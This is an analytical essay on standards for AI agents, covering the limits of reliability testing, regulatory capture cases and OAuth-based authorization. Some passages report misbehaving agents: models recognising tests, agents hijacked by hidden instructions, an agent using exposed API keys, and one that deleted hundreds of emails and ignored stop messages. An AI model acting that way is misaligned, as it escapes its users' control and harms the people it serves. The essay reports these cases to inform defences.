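Five successes out of five would only show, with the same confidence, that the agent succeeds more than about 55% of the time. Princeton's five runs can therefore show that an agent is inconsistent, which was their purpose, but not that it is reliable enough for the power grid. The calculation also assumes that the test tasks resemble the real ones and that nobody is choosing tasks to make the agent fail. Even 3,000 runs without a failure could be very weak evidence that the agent would withstand an attacker.

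A tester might also have to repeat the tests after every update. A cipher stays the same once NIST has published it, and face recognition developers submit a fixed program for testing, but an agent's supplier can change the model at any time. Princeton CITP found that newer versions were not always more reliable, and recommends retesting at regular intervals.

Independent AI testers depend more on the companies than cryptographers do. Most leading models run on the developers' own computers, so outsiders see only what the company allows. CAISI has agreements with some developers that give it better access, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which exists partly to promote American industry. In September 2025 it reported that agents built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were on average 12 times more likely than leading US models to follow malicious instructions. Other researchers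 can check the DeepSeek results because the company publishes its models' weights, but they can't check the results for a US model that its developer keeps private.

Preventing developers from tuning their models to the test is probably the hardest condition to meet. AgentDojo is public, so a developer can train a model on similar tasks, deliberately or because copies end up in the training data. Developers have also reported that models sometimes recognise when someone is testing them, which a cipher can't do. NIST could keep some tasks secret, as it does with its photos, but it would have to replace them regularly, because a company that hosts its own model can see every task the testers send.

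NIST has started with the quality of the tests. In January 2026 it published a draft, AI 800-2, on automated benchmark evaluations of language models. It covers how to choose a benchmark that fits the purpose, run it, and analyse and report the results. Clear reporting would make it easier to see that a score of 11% came from old attacks. Benchmarks can also contain errors, and Princeton's researchers found that wrong answer keys and ambiguous tasks distorted their measurements. But the draft doesn't set the score an agent needs.

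Whether that score is good enough depends on how people use the agent. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks may be a useful assistant if a person checks its work, and unacceptable if it acts alone. Engineers in other industries already require lower failure rates where a failure would do more harm, and Princeton CITP suggests that NIST do the same for agents. Someone still has to decide which harms are serious and who may take the risk, and a test can only inform that decision.

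Testing works much better on the fixed controls around an agent. In the train example, a tester can send the bank's payment system thousands of charges above $100 and check that it refuses every one. The goal is clear, the rule stays the same when the supplier updates the model, and an outsider can repeat the test. It makes little difference whether a clever attacker or a confused agent sent the charge. But no test can show whether $100 was the right limit, or whether the agent should have had the card.

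## When does industry participation become capture?

Committees and agency staff decide the questions that no test can settle, such as how much authority to give an agent. Many of their advisers work for companies that would gain from a particular answer. This is normal and often useful, because the people who build a technology tend to know most about it. It can also turn into capture, where the process serves the industry instead of the public. Accusations of capture are common, so they need a test strict enough that some of them fail.

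### A test for capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture as a process in which an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly moves regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges it should do three things:

1. Say what the public interest requires, specifically enough that a critic could prove the claim wrong.
2. Show that the policy moved away from this and towards what the industry wanted.
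3. Show that the industry meant to cause the move and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

Showing capture takes more than showing that an industry benefits from a rule or had a motive to distort it. In 1892 Richard Olney, a railroad lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the commission would come to share the railroads' view. Scholars have long quoted his letter as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it only records one interested man's prediction. They think the old US system of airline regulation comes closest to meeting their standard for capture, but they find the proof of industry intent incomplete even there.

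Participants' complaints are also weak evidence of capture. *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application* (2022) examined 41 regulations and guidance documents from the Food and Drug Administration. Groups that took part in the same process disagreed about whether it was captured, even when given a common definition. The paper argues that losers are more likely than winners to call a process captured.

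The public interest is the hardest part to define. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests measuring it by the statutes Congress has passed. That works for the European AI standards, which have to support the AI Act, but less well for NIST's voluntary guidance on agents, which mostly has no specific statute to measure against.

Capture also comes in degrees. Under *weak* capture, an industry bends a rule, but the public is still better off than with no rule. Under *strong* capture, the public would do better to scrap the rule or replace it completely. In *corrosive* capture, companies weaken a rule or its enforcement, whereas older theories mostly described companies using rules to keep rivals out.

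Carpenter and Moss wrote about government regulators, but their test also applies to private committees whose texts become law or decide who can sell a product. They admit that it may miss some real cases of capture. This is a bigger problem for committees that meet in private, because outsiders seldom see evidence of intent.

### Packing a vote

The National Fire Protection Association writes the National Electrical Code, which many US states and cities turn into law with few changes. In 1980 the company Indian Head wanted the code to allow plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, in more buildings. One of the association's expert panels approved the change, but a simple majority of the members present at the annual meeting could still reject it.

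Makers of steel conduit, including Allied Tube & Conduit, recruited 230 people to join the association, attend the meeting and vote against plastic conduit. Allied's 155 recruits included employees of divisions that sold no electrical products and the wife of a sales director. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits how to vote. Plastic conduit lost by 394 votes to 390. If all 230 recruits voted no, it would have won 390 to 164 without them.

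Indian Head appealed within the association and lost, because the steel companies had circumvented the rules without breaking them. It then sued under antitrust law, and a jury awarded it $3.8 million, which the law triples. The steel companies argued that because governments adopt the code, they were only trying to influence governments, which is legal. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court rejected this defence by seven votes to two, because a private association whose members have money at stake cannot be treated as a legislature.

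The evidence of intent and causation is about as good as it gets, but whether the result harmed the public is less clear. The steel companies argued that burning plastic gives off toxic fumes, and the Supreme Court didn't decide whether they were right. If they were, the packed vote produced a safer code for bad reasons and wouldn't meet the second part of the test. It was also only one vote, not a repeated pattern. A standards body still has good reason to throw out a packed vote before knowing which side was right, because the people who cast it hadn't considered the question.

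### Interpreting a rule against a rival

In 1971 McDonnell & Miller dominated the US market for devices that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. Hydrolevel, a small rival, had just won an important customer with a version that included a time delay. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a boiler code that nearly every state had adopted. John James, a vice-president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted the part of the code covering these devices.

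James and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, and planned a letter asking ASME about cut-offs with a time delay. ASME's staff passed the letter to Hardin, who prepared the answer. It went out on ASME's letterhead and warned that the water could fall to a dangerous level during the delay. McDonnell & Miller then told customers that Hydrolevel's product broke the code. When Hydrolevel complained, ASME replied that the code did not prohibit time delays, but it kept the safety warning. James had helped word that reply.

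In *ASME v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held ASME liable even though it had not gained from the scheme. The Court reasoned that ASME's volunteers had acted with the authority of its name and that ASME was in the best position to stop them.

This case meets the test better than the packed vote does. An accurate reading of the code is a clear measure of the public interest, ASME's later reply undercut the first letter, and the planning meeting showed intent. The scheme was also much cheaper than recruiting 230 voters. A standard for AI agents would also need interpreting, because companies will ask whether a particular set of permissions counts as least privilege. Whoever answers those questions could have as much influence as the committee that wrote the standard.

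### A hidden interest in a technical choice

Encryption depends on random numbers that an attacker can't guess. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four methods for generating them. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied one of these, Dual_EC_DRBG. NSA protects government communications and intercepts other people's, so it had an interest in strong encryption and also in being able to break it.

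The method keeps a secret number, *s*, and uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on a type of curve whose points follow their own rules of arithmetic. At each step it computes *sQ* and releases most of that point's horizontal coordinate as the random output. The horizontal coordinate of *sP* becomes the next secret. An outsider who sees the output normally can't work out that secret. But suppose someone knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. They can try the 65,536 possibilities for the missing part of the output, recover *sQ*, and multiply it by *d*:

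*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*.

Anyone who knows *d* can work out the next secret and therefore all the later output. NSA chose *P* and *Q*, and could have chosen them so as to know *d*. Emails later made public show that a NIST cryptographer asked in 2004 where *Q* came from. An engineer working on the draft replied that NSA had rejected a more open way of generating it and that he couldn't discuss this publicly.

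Microsoft researchers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson showed at a conference in 2007 that the method could contain a backdoor, but NIST kept the method in its standard. In September 2013 newspapers published documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. One of them, a budget request, listed influencing commercial encryption standards among a programme's aims. NIST then advised people to stop using the method and removed it from the standard in 2015.

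Here an intelligence agency, not an industry, steered the choice. Carpenter and Moss allow for this, since they use "regulated industry" as shorthand for any special interest. The public interest is easy to state (nobody should be able to predict the numbers), and NSA's part in the choice is well documented. The evidence of intent is strong but circumstantial, because nobody outside NSA has shown that the agency knows *d*.

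In 2014 an advisory committee reviewed NIST's work on cryptography with help from outside experts. It recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers of its own, so that it could judge NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. In its revised procedures, finished in 2016, NIST promised to be more open about how it works with NSA. The committee was right to treat the problem partly as a lack of expertise, because even honest officials can't reject advice on its merits if they can't check it. NIST will face the same problem with AI agents if only the companies that build them understand how the agents fail.

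### Patents held back

In the early 1990s, Rambus, a company that designs memory chips, belonged to JEDEC, the body that sets standards for computer memory. While members debated which features to include, Rambus was working on patent applications to cover some of them, without telling the committee. It left in 1996 and demanded royalties once manufacturers had built their products to the standards.

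The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ruled in 2006 that Rambus had deceived the committee and gained an unlawful monopoly. It concluded that a fully informed committee would have either picked different technology or made Rambus promise reasonable royalties. A federal appeals court overturned the ruling in 2008. It held that only the first outcome would have involved the kind of harm the law required, and that the FTC had not shown it would have happened. In an earlier case, another court had criticized the "staggering lack of defining details" in the committee's patent policy, which made it hard to say what Rambus had been obliged to disclose.

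Rambus's silence about its patent applications looks bad, but it doesn't prove capture, because the committee might have chosen the same technology even if Rambus had disclosed them. The case would have been easier to decide if JEDEC had told members exactly which applications to declare and when, because Rambus would then have had to declare its applications or clearly break the rule.

### Who sits on the European AI committee

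CEN and CENELEC write the AI Act's harmonised standards in a joint committee called JTC 21, which does not publish a list of members. *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, therefore searched LinkedIn and other public pages and found 143 people who mentioned the committee. Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate influence in the EU.

| Who they represent | People | Share |
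|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together make up 55%. Nearly a quarter of the corporate representatives came from US companies, including four current employees each from Microsoft and IBM.

Corporate Europe Observatory says its count is incomplete, because the Commission told it that more than 200 experts were involved. If the total was exactly 200, the count missed 57 of them, and the true share for corporations and consultancies could be anywhere from 39% to about 68%. Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to expect a bias, but consultants probably have more reason than civil servants to advertise committee work on LinkedIn.

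The European Commission has given two different accounts of the committee's makeup. In January 2025 it acknowledged to Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still the majority. In its 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, it cited a questionnaire from the committee's task group on inclusiveness, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The reply doesn't define "independents" or give the number of responses. If consultants counted as independent, Corporate Europe Observatory's sample would also show a non-industry majority (62%). The two sides may therefore disagree mostly about how to classify 24 consultants, who do not have to declare their clients.

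Headcounts are a poor measure of influence. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that at most five people there write the standards. National delegations cast the votes, and a company with offices in several countries can join several delegations. One unnamed expert described hearing people from seven countries make very similar points, then discovering that they all had the same line manager. If this happened, those people resemble the steel companies' recruits, but the account is anonymous and no published records confirm it.

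The most detailed evidence concerns ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. A Microsoft employee had edited it and was also the European committee's editor for quality management. A source told Corporate Europe Observatory that US technology companies pushed hard for the committee to adopt it as the European standard. But ISO/IEC 42001 treats risk as risk to the organisation, while the AI Act is concerned with people's health, safety and rights. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company whose hiring tool wrongly rejects qualified applicants would consider the harm to itself rather than the harm to the applicants, which is the Act's concern.

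The push failed. The Commission ruled the standard unsuitable, and the committee agreed to go through it line by line and depart from it where necessary. This undermines the claim that the companies captured the text. But the argument delayed work on quality management by more than a year, and some interviewees suspected that companies wanted the delay. That would count as corrosive capture, but no one has proved it.

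In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman about the Commission's handling of the process. The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the case on 25 November, finding no maladministration but asking for more transparency. The case was about the Commission's supervision, so it doesn't settle whether the companies did anything wrong.

### Safety claims and voluntary standards

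Companies might also shape policy by persuading governments that voluntary standards are enough. Tran and colleagues cite work by Yew and Judge showing that technical claims about AI safety can redirect oversight towards voluntary standards that favour AI firms. Deepak P. (2024) argues in *AI Safety* that governments and corporations dominate the debate on AI safety, that it has already steered some regulation in questionable directions, and that it may give harmful systems "a veneer of safety".

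Suppose an AI company publishes a way of testing agents for prompt injection, and lawmakers then drop a plan to make companies liable for agents that leak data. This could be corrosive capture, but the tests might work well, or the lawmakers might have had other reasons. Anyone alleging capture would have to show that the liability rule would have served the public better, that the company's claim about its tests helped to defeat the rule, and that the company intended this. A safety claim can be both self-serving and true, and other researchers can often check whether it is true.

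NIST's docket on agents is weak evidence for this kind of redirection. Most of the trade associations that commented asked for voluntary guidance, but NIST cannot impose anything else on companies. The redirection would happen later, if companies pointed to NIST's guidelines to persuade Congress or a regulator that binding rules were unnecessary. Researchers who suspect it should therefore look at what companies tell legislators about the guidelines as well as what they told NIST.

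Capture can also be subtler and involve no false claims. Officials who deal mainly with AI companies may come to describe problems in the companies' terms and find other approaches hard to imagine. Carpenter and Moss call this *cultural capture*, a term from the law professor James Kwak, but they count it only when companies deliberately set out to cause it. By that definition, a NIST engineer who sees prompt injection as the main threat after months of meetings with AI laboratories isn't necessarily captured. The engineer may have learned something, though a standard that neglects other threats would still be bad.

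### What industry contributes

The best argument for industry participation is that companies know things that others don't. The people who publicly warned about Dual_EC_DRBG, for example, worked for Microsoft. Corporate members of JTC 21 also know which requirements engineers could meet. The European Commission argues that applying its usual conflict-of-interest rules for expert groups would bar AI providers and deprive the committee of that expertise.

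Wallsten and Oh Lam argue that the market for agents makes capture less likely. The companies that responded to NIST work at many layers, including models, cloud services, identity, monitoring and the isolated environments where agents run. In their view, no layer is concentrated enough for one firm's preferences to define the framework.

This is a good argument that one firm won't dominate, but a weaker one that an industry won't capture the process. Several steel companies acted together in the conduit case. Model makers and cloud providers may compete fiercely and still all prefer guidance with no penalties. Some firms also work at several layers, so there are fewer separate interests than layers.

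Wallsten and Oh Lam think the standards process may be the bigger risk to competition. Their main example is agent identity, where rivals would have to build to whichever design NIST picked. They expect the choice to stick even though the guidance is voluntary, because courts, government buyers and insurers may rely on it. They see the same danger in certification schemes and in any requirement for a particular control layer.

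Even without capture, NIST could choose the best design for honest reasons and give its owner a lasting advantage. Checking whether the owner manipulated NIST would miss this problem, so NIST would also have to ask how easily competitors could implement the design and whether two designs could work together.

### Which safeguards work

The evidence for safeguards comes mostly from cases where they were missing or failed. Disclosure is the best-supported safeguard. In the Hydrolevel, Dual_EC_DRBG and Rambus cases, someone held back a fact that would have made others more careful, such as who had drafted a letter or who was applying for patents. But disclosure only helps if someone acts on it, and NIST kept Dual_EC_DRBG in its standard for about eight years after the public warning.

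JTC 21 discloses little about who takes part in its work. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) defended the process by pointing to the code of conduct that participants hear at every meeting, but that code restricts them from revealing other participants' identities and employers. Even the committee's internal platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. The Commission's objection to conflict-of-interest rules doesn't apply to disclosure, because company engineers who state their employers and consultants who name their clients can still take part.

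**Balance rules** depend on that information, since nobody can balance interests they don't know about. They also have to cover every stage. In the conduit case, the expert panel approved the plastic and an open vote reversed it. The fire association now makes new members wait 180 days before voting on its standards, a simple defence against recruiting people for one meeting. It wouldn't stop a company that joins several national bodies and stays for years.

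**Funded seats** help groups that couldn't otherwise attend. The EU gives four organisations representing small businesses, consumers, workers and environmental groups a combined €4.2 million or so a year for work on standards for everything from toys to AI. Small Business Standards chairs the JTC 21 working group on quality management, where the attempt to adopt the international standard failed, and the trade unions lead the task group on inclusiveness. This suggests that funded members can have influence, but the Commission had also ruled against the international standard, so we can't tell from the outcome how much they had. The four organisations have no vote, and the environmental group mostly just follows the AI work. One non-profit participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months to get access to documents.

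The committee's attempt to speed up may make it harder for small groups to take part. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports a new calendar with strict time limits on resolving comments. A charity with one person has to choose which comments to work on, while a company with four experts can divide them up.

The public mostly gets free access to standards too late to change them. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public interest requires disclosure of harmonised standards, which people usually had to buy. The Commission interprets the ruling as covering standards only once they are cited in the Official Journal, not drafts or minutes. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman notes that the court did not decide whether drafting documents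 should be public too. People can comment on a draft during the public enquiry without joining a national standards body. But by then the committee has made most of its choices, and commenters can't see which options it rejected or who argued against them.

Appeals have the worst record in these cases. The fire association turned down Indian Head because the steel companies had broken no rule, and James helped to word ASME's reply to Hydrolevel. Indian Head won in court about eight years after the events, and Hydrolevel about eleven. A useful appeal would go to people who had no part in the decision and who could reverse it even if it followed the letter of the rules. EU countries and the European Parliament can formally object to the substance of a harmonised standard, but only after its citation, and ordinary companies and charities don't have this right.

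People outside the committee can also check its work before it takes effect. In February 2025 about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the draft AI standards and found problems with their scope, structure and level of detail. The Commission has also decided to assess the finished standards itself. It used the consultancy Ernst & Young for earlier standards, but that firm has staff on JTC 21. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* goes further and proposes a "twin track", in which the Commission could also issue common specifications through an open public process. The Commission said in its 2026 reply that it had no current plans for common specifications, but would reconsider if the committee's standards fell short. The Commission's power to refuse a standard is valuable partly because it only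 has to show that the text fails to meet the law, without proving capture.

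## Which process suits standards for AI agent authorization?

Authorization for AI agents involves several problems at different stages of maturity. Engineers have been giving programs limited, temporary access to people's accounts since the early 2010s, so much of that work is ready for firm standards. But nobody has a dependable way to tell whether an agent is using its access as the person intended, so a committee that standardised a method now would mostly be writing down guesses.

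### One flight, two agents

Suppose Ana asks a booking agent to buy her a flight to Lisbon for under $600. The agent finds a $540 fare and passes the purchase to a second agent that handles payments. Ana's bank needs to know whose money this is, which program is asking for it and what Ana agreed to before it pays.

The usual tool is OAuth 2.0, an IETF standard that lets a person give a program access to her account without sharing her password. The booking agent sends Ana to the bank's *authorization server*. She approves the access there, and the server issues an *access token*, a piece of data that the agent presents with each request.

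Ordinary OAuth permissions are short labels such as "make payments", which can't specify a $600 limit. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, 2023) added a way to write a permission as structured data, for example a transfer of 45 euros to a named merchant. Ana's bank would still have to add a field for a maximum price, because nobody knows the fare or the airline when she approves the request. The standard lets each service define such fields.

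Jones, Nadalin and colleagues (2020), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, describe how a program can trade one token for another that has narrower permissions or a different holder. With both standards in place, the purchase could run like this:

1. Ana approves one flight of up to $600, and the server gives the booking agent a token for it.
2. The booking agent chooses the $540 fare and trades its token for one that can only pay $540 to that airline.
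3. It passes the narrower token to the payment agent, which trades it for a token in its own name.
4. The payment agent presents this last token, and the bank pays the airline.

| | First token | Narrowed token | Payment token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose authority | Ana's | Ana's | Ana's |
| Who may use it | Booking agent | Booking agent | Payment agent, on a task from the booking agent |
| Permission | One flight, up to $600, any airline | $540 to the chosen airline | $540 to the chosen airline |
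| Lifetime (invented) | 24 hours | 10 minutes | 2 minutes |

The booking agent has to narrow the token before passing it on. If it passed on the original token, the payment agent could request $600 for a different airline and still be within what Ana approved.

The payment token names Ana and, in a separate field, the agent acting for her. Jones and colleagues call this *delegation*. They also allow *impersonation*, in which the bank sees only Ana. A company can therefore fully comply with the standard without showing the bank that an agent was involved.

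Most access tokens are *bearer* tokens, which work for whoever holds them. An OAuth extension called Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) ties each token to a secret key that the agent keeps. The agent signs every request with that key, so a thief who copies the token can't use it. But DPoP doesn't protect against an attacker who takes over the agent with hidden instructions, because the agent still has its key and will sign whatever it sends.

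### Where the chain can break

The bank's server can check that $540 is less than $600 because the bank defined both fields. Comparing permissions across companies is much harder. According to Lodderstedt and colleagues, there is no standard way to determine which of two arbitrary permissions allows more. At one service, permission to write includes permission to read, and at another it may not. If Ana gave her approval at a travel site and the payment agent used it at a bank, neither company's server could automatically check whether the second permission was narrower than the first.

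The bank also has to keep a running total. Suppose a hijacked booking agent trades its first token twice, once for a token to pay one airline $540 and once for a token to pay another $540. Each new token is within the limit, but together they authorize $1,080 in payments. A server that checks each request only against the original approval would allow both.

Cancelling one agent's access may not cancel the access it has passed on to another. Suppose Ana changes her mind after the third step and revokes the booking agent's token. Jones and colleagues treat each exchange as a one-time event that creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one, so the payment agent's token keeps working unless the bank has built something extra to cancel it. A token with a two-minute lifetime would expire within two minutes, but one with a 30-day lifetime could keep working for up to a month after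 Ana cancelled. Short lifetimes are a crude substitute for revocation, but they work even when nobody has built a way to cancel the later tokens.

The standard covers longer chains less well. A token can list earlier agents inside the field for the current one, but those names are for information only, and services are not supposed to base access decisions on them. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that the standard has no common rules for extending or checking the list across several exchanges. If Ana's payment passed through five agents, the bank might have to accept the first four names without verifying them.

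### Passwords, permanent keys and constant prompts

Ana could skip all of this by giving the agent her bank password. NIST reported in August 2026 that the practice has quickly become common, both at home and at work. The bank then can't distinguish the agent from Ana, and the $600 limit exists only in the instructions she typed. To cut the agent off, she has to change her password, which also cuts off anything else that uses it.

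Developers often take a similar shortcut with an API key, a fixed string that gives any program holding it access to a whole service. NIST warns that developers leave these keys unprotected in configuration files and logs, where an agent looking for another way to finish its task might find and use one. Running an agent under a person's computer account has the same weakness, because the agent can access everything that person can.

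NIST expects a more cautious design, in which the agent asks Ana before every step, to fail. Attackers who have someone's password sometimes send login prompts to the victim's phone until she taps "approve" to make them stop. An agent that asks 40 times a day would likewise train Ana to approve requests just to make them stop. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used way of connecting agents to tools and data, also lets an agent ask its user for more information. The protocol specifically warns against using this to ask for her password, which would bring back the shared-password problem.

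NIST mentions "flight plans" as one remedy, in which the person approves a whole plan at the start instead of each action. Ana could approve the flight, the price limit and the date together, and be prompted again only if no fare is under $600.

Writing a limit into an agent's instructions does not replace authorization. *Comment on NIST NCCoE Concept Paper* describes how an agent deleted hundreds of emails belonging to Meta's director of AI alignment in February 2026. She had given it full access to her email and told it to confirm before acting, but it dropped that instruction when it condensed its memory to save space. It ignored her messages telling it to stop, and she had to disconnect the hardware. A token without permission to delete would have prevented this even after the agent dropped the instruction.

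### Who is writing what

| Body | Work | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| IETF | Token exchange, detailed permissions, DPoP | Proposed Standards (2020 and 2023) |
| IETF | Transaction Tokens and WIMSE, which carry identity and authority between running programs | In development |
| Individual IETF participants | Chains of agents, ways to look up a service's permission format | Drafts from April and June 2026 |
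| OpenID Foundation | AuthZEN, a common way for a service to ask a separate policy system whether to allow an action | Specification available |
| FIDO Alliance | Credentials for agents, tied to their users | Early work |
| Agentic AI Foundation | MCP, which uses OAuth for authorization | In wide use |
| NIST | Guidelines on protecting tokens | Final since September 2026 |
| NIST | Demonstration of agent identity and authorization | Planned |

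The table omits a lot of guidance from industry groups. It also makes the work look more coordinated than it is, since no single body decides how the pieces fit together.

NIST comes closest to that role, but mostly as a convener. Under its AI Agent Standards Initiative, launched in February 2026, it hosts technical meetings and looks for gaps in existing standards, while the National Science Foundation pays for work on the security of open-source agent protocols. One stated aim of the initiative is "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". That is unlikely to help NIST's experts when they need votes from other countries at ISO.

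In October, Booth and three NIST colleagues published design tenets for systems that manage agents' identities. Tenets are looser than a specification, so a company can apply them with any protocol. However, two companies could follow them and still be unable to read each other's tokens.

People who have run into particular problems do the detailed drafting at the IETF. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026), by an employee of the Austrian bank Raiffeisen, would let programs look up which permission formats a service accepts. At present a server must refuse any format it doesn't recognise, so Ana's agent could use an unfamiliar bank only after a developer had read that bank's documentation. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to record who is acting for whom across several kinds of token. Neither is an IETF standard. McGuinness's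 April version was due to lapse on 1 November, and Prasad and colleagues' June version lapses on 17 December.

Ana's bank has no control over the software on her phone, and FIDO, the industry alliance behind passkeys, is trying to solve a similar problem. McConvey (2026), in *Agents are going rogue, and it's up to the identity sector*, reports that the identity-checking company iProov and GLEIF, which runs a worldwide system of identifiers for companies, are also working on ways to verify agents and obtain human approval.

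### What is ready for a standard

Between two parties, engineers know how to give an agent its own identity, record that it acts for someone else, limit how long its authority lasts and cancel a token. The remaining disagreements are mostly about details, but some matter, such as whether copies of an agent should share an identity. A popular booking agent might run as thousands of copies at once. If they all share one identity, the bank can't tell which copy misbehaved and can't block it without blocking the rest. Another IETF draft, by Sharif, would give each copy a credential that it cannot pass on. The bank could then identify and block a single copy, but thousands of identities would have to be issued and retired each day. In February NIST asked whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only as long as a task, and there is still no agreed answer.

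Methods are less mature for handling chains of several agents, comparing permissions across companies, and making a cancellation reach every later token. People have proposed workable designs for all three, but few have run them between companies with no existing arrangement.

Intent is much further from a standard. Suppose Ana told the agent that she was flying to her sister's wedding, and it bought a $540 flight that lands the day after. The price, airline and tokens were all in order, so the bank had no reason to refuse. Her bank could add a field for the arrival date, turning that part of her intent into a permission that software can check. But she would also want a reasonable layover, an airport near the church and a seat for her daughter. Each extra field makes the approval screen longer, and people will approve a screen with 30 fields as reflexively as they approve 30 separate prompts.

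In its February paper, NIST asked how an agent might convey the intent of its actions. The simplest answer is a field in which the agent states its purpose. That could help an honest agent explain itself, but an agent following an attacker's hidden instructions might well write "booking a flight for Ana" in the same field. Kotz, in *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*, reports that two industry coalitions want records to separate human intent from what the agent did. This is sensible, but it requires someone to have recorded what Ana intended.

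### Extend the old standards or build new ones?

In its August post, NIST favors extending existing identity standards. It considers shared passwords, permanent keys and excessive access to be old problems, and says these standards already contain the main remedies. Token Exchange gives this view some support. In 2020, well before companies were deploying AI agents widely, Jones and colleagues wrote that a program with its own identity acting for someone else is "in a sense" that person's agent.

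At least one large company has put these ideas into practice. Okta's *Securing the agentic enterprise* describes how Uber gave its agents cryptographic identities and exchanges tokens at every step, so that a tool at the end of the chain can identify the person who started it. Okta adds that most companies could never build this themselves, which is plausible, though Okta sells a product that does it for them. Uber's task is also easier than that of Ana's bank, because Uber controls both ends of most of its connections.

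People who want a new approach argue that the existing authorization model assumes the wrong kind of program. Artis, writing for the Cloud Security Alliance, says agents are unpredictable and short-lived and need permissions set while they run. Most organisations are in their first year of serious use of agents, so Artis thinks they should design credentials for agents now rather than fix problems later. This is Collingridge's argument for acting while a technology is still easy to change. SpruceID proposes identity wallets for agents, which would hold digital credentials that other parties can verify.

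A reader from the company Hushmesh made a different argument in a comment on NIST's August post. Existing identity systems provide assurance about an agent, but anyone who accepts it must also trust the agent's operator, the operator's staff and the way it stores its keys. When agents from different organisations work together, each organisation adds another party to trust. If each of five organisations has an independent 1% chance a year of losing control of its keys, the chance that at least one does is about 4.9%. Hushmesh wants new identifiers that make these dependencies verifiable. They would help Ana's bank see whom it was relying on, but they wouldn't make any of those organisations more secure.

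The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Artis's design follows the IETF's WIMSE work, which NIST counts among the standards that build on existing ones. Much of the complaint about old standards also applies to permissions in general, so a new type of credential would be no better at stopping an agent from booking a flight that lands after the wedding.

Current deployment favours extending existing standards, at least for now. The OpenID Foundation (2026) told NIST that users and agents already expect detailed answers from identity systems that are still maturing. If companies have not yet installed the controls that IETF standards have offered since 2020 and 2023, a new architecture would delay them further. New designs make most sense where existing ones offer the least, such as between organisations that have never dealt with each other. Someone could test this with fairly little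 effort by building the same five-company purchase with both the old and new designs and counting what each bank could verify.

### Matching each part to a process

| Part of the problem | Suitable process |
|---|---|
| Tokens, chains of agents, cancellation | Protocol work that starts from running code |
| Making the parts work together inside an organisation | Demonstration project |
| Token lifetimes, key storage, when to ask a person | Voluntary guidance |
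| Minimum requirements for buyers and regulators | Formal standard, once the protocols settle |
| Whether an action matches what the person meant | Research and testing |

Token formats and delegation chains suit the IETF and the OpenID Foundation because mistakes in them show up quickly. Two teams build the exchange separately and connect their programs, and the bank either accepts the token or rejects it. The teams can also attack the design, such as by trying to trade a $540 token for a $600 one. This meets most of the conditions that made open testing work for ciphers.

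MCP shows the speed and the drawbacks of building first. Anthropic released it in November 2024 without a standard way to authorize access to remote tools. It added one based on OAuth in March 2025, revised it that June, and handed the protocol to a new foundation under the Linux Foundation in December. A formal committee would barely have started voting by then. But developers had connected agents to tools for months before the authorization rules existed, and some of the habits they formed then are probably among those NIST now criticizes.

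A second risk is that protocol writers offer options instead of making a choice. Prasad and colleagues define six profiles for chains of agents. Having more than one is useful, since a company may not want every supplier to see which other agents it uses. But if two products each supported one profile, picked independently and at random, they would match only one time in six. A working group should probably require every product to support at least one common profile. Companies with products already on sale would have the most to lose from the choice of that profile, and Simcoe's findings on commercial stakes suggest the group would get stuck on it.

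Companies that run their own agents have less difficulty with any single standard than with getting half a dozen to work together in products they can buy. A demonstration project suits this problem well. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, plans to build working examples in its laboratory from commercial products and publish a practice guide. It has suggested agents for office work, security analysis and software development as test cases. Engineers would learn where the standards leave gaps, and the centre intends to report those findings to the standards bodies.

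The vendors whose products go into the laboratory will get publicity, and their way of combining the parts could become the default without a vote. NIST could reduce this risk by building each example twice with competing products. Progress has also been slow for such a fast-moving subject. In November, nine months after the concept paper, Galluzzo was still describing the project as planned. The first round leaves out agents from untrusted outside sources, and Ana's bank would see her booking agent as one of these. Consumers will therefore depend for longer on whatever FIDO, the banks and the payment networks agree among themselves.

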